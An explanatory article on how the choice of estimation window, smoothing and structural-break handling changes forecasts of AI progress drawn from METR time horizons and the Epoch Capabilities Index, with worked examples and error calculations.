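# Choosing smoothing and memory length when forecasting AI progress from benchmarks

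## What is being forecast, and what does memory length mean?

Forecasts of AI progress often begin with a chart. Each dot stands for an AI model, with its release date along the bottom and its score on a test of ability up the side. The forecaster draws a line through the dots and extends it to the right. The forecast depends on which dots the forecaster includes and how much weight each one gets. A line through the last year's results can rise at a very different rate from a line through all of them. Memory length is how far back the data that materially affect a forecast reach. Forecasters of sales and prices have argued about it for decades.

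The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by how many a model completes successfully. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein explains that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until scores reach 100%, or whatever lower ceiling the errors in the benchmark allow. The benchmark is then saturated and can't show further improvement. It also can't distinguish between models that are too weak to solve any of its tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GPT and the more capable GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Because a benchmark only distinguishes between models in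 the middle of its range, and recent benchmarks have tended to saturate within a year or two, measuring a trend over many years requires a scale that covers a wider range of ability.

### Two longer rulers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out the file most likely to hold a password takes seconds, writing a script that converts data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful human run.

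Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline, one curve per model. In a slightly rearranged form it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h, p is one half. So h is the length of task that the model completes half the time, and this is its time horizon. The other number, β, sets how sharply success falls off around that point. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those two figures together imply a β very close to 1, and the formula then gives the model about a one-in-five chance on a four-hour task.

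The minutes in a 59-minute horizon measure how hard the task is, not how long the model works. METR explains on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

The last step puts the horizons on a chart against release dates, with a logarithmic vertical scale. On such a scale equal heights stand for equal ratios, so going from one minute to two takes as much room as going from one hour to two. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals climbs by the same height in every interval, which makes a straight line. That is why a straight line on a log scale means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares:

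log(horizon) = a + b × release date

With natural logarithms, one doubling is a rise of 0.693, so a slope of b per year gives a doubling time of 0.693/b years. A slope of 1.19 gives 0.58 years, or 212 days, the figure the paper reported for 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the horizon multiplies by about 3.3 each year.

The research organisation Epoch AI instead keeps the ordinary benchmarks and links them together in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Suppose several models are tested on two benchmarks and all score much lower on the second. The second is therefore harder, and a model tested only on that one can still be compared with the rest. The fit uses all the results at once to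 estimate a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a steepness for every benchmark, that best reproduce the observed scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Steepness determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume any trend over time.

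The ECI's units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI has risen roughly linearly, but when Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI therefore behaves like a logarithm of the horizon, and a linear rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. If the ECI rose 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

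Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same chart on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. The size of an ECI point depends on the S-curve that Epoch AI assumed, though he grants that a different curve would leave the chart's overall shape much the same. He worries more that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests and the models evolve together. When both series seem to speed up at the same date, a shared measurement flaw might explain it. Forecasting the ECI therefore means forecasting an index rather than capability itself, and a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another. Some apparent changes of pace that make old data look out of date may come from the choice of scale.

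### Levels, slopes and breaks

A trend line has a level, which is its current height, and a slope, which is how fast it rises. A break is a date at which either one changes. Suppose horizons are doubling every seven months and a new training method doubles them all overnight, after which growth continues at the old rate. Only the level has changed, and every date in the old forecast moves seven months earlier. If horizons instead begin to double every four months, the slope has changed. After 28 months the old forecast is too low by a factor of eight, and the gap keeps widening, so missing a break in the slope is a much worse mistake than missing one in the level.

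Statisticians call a series non-stationary when its statistical properties, such as its mean or growth rate, change over time. Any rising series is non-stationary in its mean, but this causes little trouble if the growth rate is steady, because a straight line can capture the trend. Choosing a memory length becomes hard when the growth rate also changes.

Most forecasts of AI progress use a frontier series, which includes only models that beat every earlier model on the measure used. This excludes the many cheaper or weaker models that companies release alongside them.

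### Three ways to set the memory

The crudest method is an estimation window, in which the forecaster picks a start date and fits the trend only to later results. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its time horizons, it gave separate doubling times for the whole period from 2019, for 2023 onwards and for 2024 onwards. It is hard to justify ignoring a result from the day before the start date while giving full weight to one from the day after, but the method is easy to understand and check.

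Weights that decay with age avoid a sudden cutoff. If a result loses half its weight every six months, one from two years ago still counts, at a sixteenth of the weight of a new one. Exponential smoothing works this way. It keeps a running estimate and moves it toward each new observation by a fraction of the gap between them. This fraction, called the smoothing constant, is between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a short memory.

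The forecaster can also fit one curve to all the data. Old results then keep their full weight, and the shape of the curve determines what they imply about the present. A straight line has the same slope in 2019 as today, while the slope of a line that bends upward can change, and the old data help determine how much it bends. The right shape is hard to know. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve did (a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date). It rejects curves that level off, because there is no sign of a slowdown yet and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A later analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refits the data with several shapes and reaches the conclusion in its title. So a forecaster who uses all the data still makes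 a judgement about memory when choosing the curve.

With all three methods, a shorter memory makes the forecast more sensitive to noise, but a longer one makes it depend more on past trends that may have ended. Suppose a horizon truly doubles every six months, but the newest measurement is twice as high as it should be. A line from a model one year older to the newest one shows three doublings instead of two, which gives a doubling time of four months. A line covering six years shows thirteen doublings instead of twelve, which gives a doubling time of about five and a half months. Two years after the newest measurement, the one-year line is too high by a factor of eight and the six-year line by a factor of about two and a half.

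Kwa and colleagues chose a long memory for this reason. Their early data covered only 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling about every six months, but the 2024 models alone gave a doubling about every three months. They judged that no extrapolation from so short a series would be robust, so they wrote a set of very short tasks that let them measure models back to GPT-2. There is also evidence against a long memory. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to frontier capabilities at the start of September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, took over the frontier. They chose that date to make the forecast perform as badly as possible, so the result is weak evidence of how often such misses happen. But a forecaster in early 2025 who saw one or two results above the line could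 not have told from those results alone whether the measurements were off or the slope had changed.

### What makes the data awkward

METR's series has few data points. Version 1.1 covered 14 models at its release, 11 of which had set a record. It had no new estimates for models from before 2023, so the long trend still relied on three older estimates, for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A window that starts in 2024 leaves only a handful of points to estimate both a level and a slope.

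The results also come at irregular intervals. In METR's series, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 15, 22 and 12 months apart, while in February 2026 METR posted measurements of five models. A rule that keeps "the last four results" would therefore have had a memory of four years in 2023 and a few months in 2026. Some gaps are unrelated to AI progress, because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. After its May 2026 update, it still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

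The estimates also have large measurement errors. METR (2026) put the usual error bar at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. Much of this error is shared across models, because tasks that happen to be easy for one model tend to be easy for the others. This shared error raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, so METR trusts the slope more than any single point.

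That defence is weaker for the most recent data, which a short memory relies on. Only the longest tasks can test the newest models, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other lengths were estimates. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) judged that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the truth. It also judged that the estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models, barely affect those of the old ones, and so make the trend look too steep. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next revision, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*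 (2026) reports that many of these would take humans far longer than the original ones.

Old values can also change. Epoch AI refits the whole ECI whenever new results come in, so a model's score may shift slightly without a new test. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake and lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. A backtest fits a method to data up to a past date and scores its forecasts of what came later. Revisions can make the result misleading, because today's version of the 2024 data is not quite what a forecaster had in 2024.

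A series made only of record-setting models adds its own bias. Among several models of about equal ability, the one whose measurement happened to err upward sets the record, and its inflated score then keeps out later models that are actually slightly better. A frontier series also can never fall. If progress stalled, the series would gain no new points, and a line fitted to the existing ones would keep rising at the old rate until somebody decided that too much time had passed without a new record.

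## How far do the start date and the task set move a forecast?

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR published doubling times for its three estimation windows on both the old suite and the new one, so the effects of the start date and the tasks can be seen separately. The table gives these doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR reported them. Its last two columns extend each trend on the new suite from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes on that suite.

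| Data used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Horizon implied for 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 [162, 223] | 196.5 | July 2028 | 8.6 hours |
| From 2023 | 165.3 [129, 211] | 130.8 [107, 161] | September 2027 | 10.8 hours |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | February 2027 | 15.2 hours |

The target of 167 hours is about a month of full-time work. METR used it in its first forecast, in March 2025, and predicted that a model would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

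### From a doubling time to a date

The arithmetic is short. Opus 4.5's 320 minutes are 5.33 hours, and 167 hours is 31.3 times as long. Since log₂(31.3) is about 4.97, the horizon has to double almost five times:

date reached = release date + doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The remaining five or so doublings take 976 days at 196.5 days per doubling, 650 days at 130.8, and 440 days at 88.6. The longest and shortest forecasts are more than seventeen months apart, and they differ only in the date from which the forecaster starts counting results. Each ten days added to the doubling time delays the forecast by about fifty days.

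METR's confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing a start date. For the window from 2023, the interval of 107 to 161 days gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028, and the forecasts from the other two windows both fall outside it. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks were sampled, but the start date stays the same in every resample.

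Estimates from very short windows are also sensitive to how the forecaster handles the few models in them. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024, 135 days in 2025 so far and 210 days historically. His figure for 2024 is about twice the three months that Kwa and colleagues found.

### The last point or the fitted line

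All the forecasts in the table start from Opus 4.5's measurement. A forecaster could instead start from the fitted line's value on the day Opus 4.5 was released. If the measurement is twice that value, starting from the measurement makes the forecast date one doubling time earlier, which is three months with the shortest window and six and a half months with the longest.

If a forecast starts from the last data point, its level depends on a single observation and includes all of that model's measurement error. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, starting from the low end puts a model with a 167-hour horizon in January 2028, and starting from the high end puts it in April 2027. Later corrections to the starting point also move the forecast. Lowering it by 20%, the largest reduction that METR's March 2026 correction made to recent horizons,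 delays the forecasts by four to nine weeks, even if the slope stays the same.

Starting the forecast from the fitted line averages out the errors of all the models in the window. But if growth sped up partway through, a straight line through the whole window runs below the newest models, so the forecast starts from a level that AI has already passed.

With the long window, changing the starting model moves the forecast by seven months. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. If the horizon keeps doubling every 196.5 days from there, it reaches 167 hours in February 2029. Extending the same trend from Opus 4.5, released nine months later, gives July 2028. The second date is earlier because the horizon doubled 2.4 times in those nine months, compared with 1.4 times on the trend. So the July 2028 forecast has a long memory only in its slope, which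 comes from seven years of data, because its level depends on a single model.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast built this way. On 14 January 2026, Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three windows in the table are compatible with that measurement.

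### What Mythos Preview could settle

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, looked like a better test. By then the three trends implied horizons of 8.6, 10.8 and 15.2 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The estimate is closest to the shortest window's forecast of 15.2 hours, but the interval includes all three forecasts. The longest window's forecast of 8.6 hours is only a few minutes above the lower bound.

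Even that result depends on the date used. METR had tested an early version in March. Alexander Barry, who has analysed the time horizons for METR, points out that it seems to have been notably less capable than the version launched in April. Moving the forecast date three weeks earlier, to mid-March, gives forecasts of 7.9, 9.6 and 12.7 hours. The longest window's forecast then falls just below the interval, so the long trend no longer passes.

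This result is only weak evidence for short memory. After four and a half months, the highest forecast was only 1.8 times the lowest, a smaller gap than METR's usual error bar. That ratio doubles about every 160 days, so a later test would separate the forecasts more clearly. The three trends implied horizons of 19, 36 and 90 hours for 20 November 2026. A good measurement could distinguish between these, but METR's 1.1 suite couldn't measure horizons that long.

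### The same models on different tasks

When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though no model had changed. The worked example gives March 2028 with the old figures (289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 165.3 days per doubling) and September 2027 with the new ones, so the revision moved the forecast half a year earlier.

The trend from 2023 became steeper because older models' estimates fell and recent ones rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. GPT-4 is at the start of the 2023 window, where lowering a point tilts the line most, but near the middle of the series from 2019, where it hardly tilts the line. This helps explain why the long trend's doubling time stayed at 196 days. The three values carried over from before 2023 also kept the early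 end of the line in place. The straight line fitted the combined series slightly less well than before, as one would expect when the middle falls and the recent end rises, a pattern that looks just like an acceleration on a chart.

Along with the new tasks, METR adopted different software for running the models and re-estimated fewer of them, so the new trend rests on 11 record-setting models instead of 17. The software had some effect on the old tasks, where GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the horizons barely differed. METR concluded that the tasks and random variation between runs account for most of the change.

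METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall. The new doubling time is inside the old one's confidence interval, but that interval describes the variation expected from an entirely fresh set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the two suites are the same. A shift of this size from replacing only some of the tasks is therefore more notable than the interval suggests.

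A forecast of "month-long tasks" means little unless it specifies the tasks, because time horizons can differ widely between task sets even when doubling times are similar. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) for models from June 2023 to February 2026, close to METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months. But Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's suite, and GPT-4 had 24 minutes compared with about 4. Extended from Opus 4.6, the WeirdML trend would reach 167 hours around the end of 2026, nine months before METR's trend from 2023 does.

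### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures left to set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the confidence interval then widens dramatically.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours. At 130.8 days per doubling, that would move the date forecast from Opus 4.6 about four months later or two months earlier.

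Running each task more times doesn't solve this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task are all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent, about 60% would be. A model that has completed a task once will probably complete it again, so a second attempt adds much less information than a second task would.

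Long tasks are expensive to add. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR has often used estimates of human time instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, the share with a measured human time fell from 43% in the old suite (6 of 14) to 16% in the new one.

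Some of the estimates are clearly poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* discusses HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. It reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one of the contributor's own tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. One wrong entry among 228 would have little effect if many other tasks offset it, but it can matter when it is among the few tasks that determine the newest models' horizons.

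Long tasks were already scarce before the models reached 16 hours. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 argued in December 2025 that all of that year's frontier progress took place between one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such material for safety reasons. That is a guess, but a company's choice of training data could affect the chart without any change in general ability. A lab that trained heavily on these contests could gain a longer horizon, even without meaning to.

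### Does the method produce the straight line?

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic criticism that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve METR fits to each model's results. The post used only each model's overall success rate, fitted logistic curves with the same steepness for every model, and still got the familiar straight line. The line did not depend on which tasks a model had completed, so the horizon might add little to an ordinary score.

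A METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth in horizons. Another commenter estimated success at each task length from nearby tasks only, without fitting an overall curve. The intervals were wider, because each estimate used fewer tasks, but the trend was similar. The criticism therefore fails on the narrow question of whether the trend depends on the logistic curve.

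By the researcher's own explanation, however, the horizon grows exponentially because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on the suite have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter worked out that Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. Converted to minutes, these scores gave Opus 4.5 about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. Whether five percentage points amount to a doubling depends on how human time relates to difficulty for an AI.

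Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty depends on the time it takes a human. They note that fitting the horizons doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. They fit a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same height on METR's chart. On all twelve measures they tried, their version predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard one.

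The models most affected have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. This matters for the start date because GPT-4, which anchors the window from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Part of the difference between windows may come from models passing through a range of task lengths where tasks that took humans longer were only slightly harder.

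Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' underlying abilities without converting them to minutes. Once rescaled to fit the same chart, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its values in minutes are unreliable. But the pattern may not hold for tasks of 50 or 500 hours. If difficulty doesn't rise with task length over part of that range, horizons will shoot up when models reach it, and a forecaster will see a break in the trend that comes from measuring ability by task length.

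### The new ruler of November 2026

METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This doubling time is between January's figures for the windows starting in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, horizons would grow from 27 hours to 167 hours by about September 2027. January's window from 2023 gave the same month, but the new forecast starts from a lower level and rises faster.

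The new levels should not go on the same line as the old ones. Someone who joined Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April to the 27 hours in November would get a doubling time of about ten months and might announce a sharp slowdown, although the report itself found very fast growth. The same problem affects scoring the January forecasts, which implied 19, 36 and 90 hours for late November. The shortest window may have overshot threefold, but the change of tasks may also explain some of the gap. In January, new tasks alone could account for most of a 55% change in GPT-5's horizon, and the November suite differs more, since it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. A fair test needs the same models measured on both suites. Doubling times are safer to compare than levels because each comes from a single scale, but they too shifted by a fifth in January.

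The November report also included tasks that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested. A forecast from the 3.6-month trend is about coding and optimisation work, and it is unclear how far it applies to work that a program cannot score.

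### Slower growth on real work?

Witkin had already objected in January, in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks were too artificial to support conclusions about real jobs. METR lists several differences between its tasks and real work: a program scores every task, no task involves interacting with other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. If these differences made every horizon too long by the same factor, they would raise the trend's level without changing its slope.

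In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the slope is wrong as well, using records of how AI performs on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates the 80% success horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the real-work and predicted horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would stay eighteen months behind the benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

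The underlying figures only partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these rates into METR's logistic formula, using the middle of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve flattened because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The calculation is rough, since it uses only two bands and extrapolates well beyond them to get the 80% figures, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about which success rate to forecast.

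The task set behind the OpenAI series also changes over time. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Even if the model stays the same, the average rises when researchers delegate more monitoring and falls when they delegate harder work. METR can rerun an old model on new tasks to measure how much the change in tasks affects its results, but nobody can rerun last March's agents on researchers' October requests under the same working conditions.

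## How much old data should be kept after growth speeds up?

METR's doubling times fall as the window gets shorter, from 196.5 days for results since 2019 to 88.6 days for results since 2024. An acceleration would produce this pattern. If growth did speed up, including some results from before the break can still improve the forecast, even though they come from a slower period. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) describes using only data from after the break as the standard solution and shows that it is often not the best one.

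### Noise and bias in a fitted slope

It is easiest to measure horizons in doublings, by taking logarithms to base 2. The slope is then in doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Suppose the window holds n results spaced d months apart, and each result misses the true trend by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The least-squares slope is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

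where tᵢ is a release date, t̄ the average date and yᵢ the measured horizon in doublings. The variance of this slope is σ² divided by the sum in the denominator. With even spacing that sum equals d²n(n² − 1)/12, so

variance of slope = 12σ² / (d²n(n² − 1))

The variance of the fitted slope falls roughly with the cube of the window's length, so doubling the window cuts the variance to about an eighth. A longer window includes more results, which helps average out errors, but most of the gain comes from the longer time span, because an error of the same size tilts a long line less than a short one.

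To see how old data pull the slope towards the old rate, it helps to rewrite the fitted slope as a weighted average of the growth rates between neighbouring results. The rate between result i and result i + 1 has the weight

6i(n − i) / (n(n² − 1))

The weights add up to one. They are small at both ends of the window and largest in the middle, so a straight line mostly measures how fast horizons were growing halfway through the window. If growth rose from g₁ to g₂ at the break, and the intervals before the break have a combined weight of s, the fitted slope is too low by s(g₂ − g₁) on average. The average squared error combines both problems:

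mean squared error = s²(g₂ − g₁)² + 12σ² / (d²n(n² − 1))

Reaching a little past the break adds little bias, since the oldest intervals have the smallest weights, and it reduces the noise a lot.

### A worked case

Suppose a new result arrives every two months, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. This much noise is realistic because METR's usual error bar is a factor of two, or one doubling, each way, which is about two standard deviations if it is a 95% interval. Suppose also that growth sped up a year ago from one doubling every seven months to one every four, with no jump in the level. The slope therefore rose by 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107 doublings per month.

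A 12-month window holds seven results, counting both ends, and has no bias. Its variance is 3/1344, which gives a standard deviation of 0.047. A 16-month window holds nine results and has a standard deviation of 0.032. Two of its eight intervals come from before the break, with weights of 8/120 and 14/120, so s is 0.183 and the bias is 0.020. The root mean square error for the 16-month window is √(0.032² + 0.020²) = 0.038.

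| Window | Noise in slope | Bias in slope | Root mean square slope error | Doubling time at the average fitted slope | Error two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 4.0 months | 1.4 doublings |
| 16 months | 0.032 | −0.020 | 0.038 | 4.3 months | 1.2 doublings |
| 24 months | 0.019 | −0.054 | 0.057 | 5.1 months | 1.7 doublings |
| 60 months | 0.005 | −0.095 | 0.095 | 6.5 months | 3.1 doublings |

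No other window length does better than 16 months, which includes four months of data from before the break. A 20-month window has an error of 0.046, slightly lower than that of a window starting at the break. A 24-month window is centred on the break, so its slope is on average exactly halfway between the two growth rates.

The five-year window is the most misleading because it looks the most precise. An interval based only on its noise would run from about 0.145 to 0.165 doublings per month, but the true rate is 0.25.

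The last column shows how far each fitted line is from the true trend when extended two years. This distance includes errors in the line's level as well as its slope, and 16 months is still the best window. Its forecasts are typically off by 1.2 doublings (a factor of 2.3), compared with 3.1 doublings (a factor of more than eight) for the five-year window.

### When the answer flips

The best window depends on the noise relative to the change in slope. In this case, stopping at the break is best only if the noise is below about 0.16 doublings. With noise of 0.1, the error is 0.009 for the 12-month window and 0.021 for the 16-month window. METR's measurements are much noisier than that. With noise of 0.5 and a new rate of one doubling every four months, a 14-month window would have a lower error than a 12-month one even if horizons hadn't been growing at all before the break.

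A longer window works better when the data are noisier. If the noise rises from half a doubling to one doubling, the best window is 20 months, with an error of 0.062. The 12-month and 60-month windows are then about equally bad, with errors of 0.094 and 0.096.

A smaller break has a similar effect. Suppose the doubling time fell from five months to four, with noise back at 0.5. The five-year window has an error of 0.045 and the 12-month window 0.047, so ignoring the break is slightly better than discarding everything before it. A 20-month window does better than either, with an error of 0.030. If the doubling time fell only from 4.5 months to four, the five-year window's error is about half the 12-month window's. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, likewise conclude that forecasters should ignore small breaks, and find that in macroeconomic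 series the breaks that matter for forecasting are much rarer than standard tests indicate.

Old data help most soon after a break. Six months after the change from seven months to four, only four results date from the break or later. A line fitted to those four has an error of 0.112, worse than the five-year window's 0.104. The best window is 12 months, half of it from before the break, with an error of 0.071. Two years after the break, extending the window past it barely helps. The best window is then 28 months, which lowers the error only from 0.019 to 0.017.

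These results agree with the general conditions that Pesaran and Timmermann derive. A forecaster should keep more old data when the break is small, when few results have come in since, and when the noise rose at the break. The last condition probably holds for METR's series, whose intervals are widest for the strongest models. If the past year's results have noise of one doubling and older results have noise of half a doubling, the best window in the worked case is 18 months. Its error is 0.053, compared with 0.094 for the 12-month window.

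A jump in the level can reverse this advice. If horizons also jumped by one doubling at the break, the older results sit lower and make the fitted line steeper. The 16-month window then overstates the slope by 0.039 and does slightly worse than the 12-month one. In the 24-month window, the jump and the change in slope happen to almost cancel out, leaving an error of only 0.019, but a forecaster who doesn't know the size of the jump can't rely on this.

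### Weights instead of a cutoff

A window has to count each old result fully or not at all. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, work out what weights would be best instead. Their simplest case is a series that varies around a constant mean until the mean shifts once. For AI, the series could be the growth in each period. The best weights then take just two values, one for all observations before the break and a higher one for all those after it. If there are N observations before the break and the mean shifts by λ standard deviations of the noise,

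weight of a new observation / weight of an old one = 1 + Nλ²

With 24 old observations, six new ones and a shift of half a standard deviation, the best weighting gives each new observation seven times the weight of an old one, but the old data still have 36% of the total weight. Apart from the unavoidable error due to noise in the next observation, the expected squared error is 0.106 times the noise variance with the best weights, 0.167 with the new data alone and 0.193 with equal weights. If the shift is two standard deviations, the old data have only 4% of the total weight, and dropping them barely increases the error.

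Old data can be even more useful if the forecaster models the break. In the worked case, fitting all 60 months with a line that bends at the known break date gives a slope error of 0.033 and no bias, which beats the best single window. The old results help to estimate the level at which the new trend starts, which makes the estimate of its slope more precise. But this requires the right date and no jump in the level. If the forecaster allows for a jump, the error rises back to 0.047, the same as for the 12-month window.

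In practice, forecasters don't know the date of the break. Pesaran and colleagues show that uncertainty about the date generally matters more than uncertainty about the size of the break. They simulated series of 100 observations with a break before the last ten, estimated the date of the break, and forecast using only the data after the estimated date. Compared with ignoring the break, this raised the mean squared error by 3% when the shift was half a standard deviation and cut it by 74% when the shift was two standard deviations.

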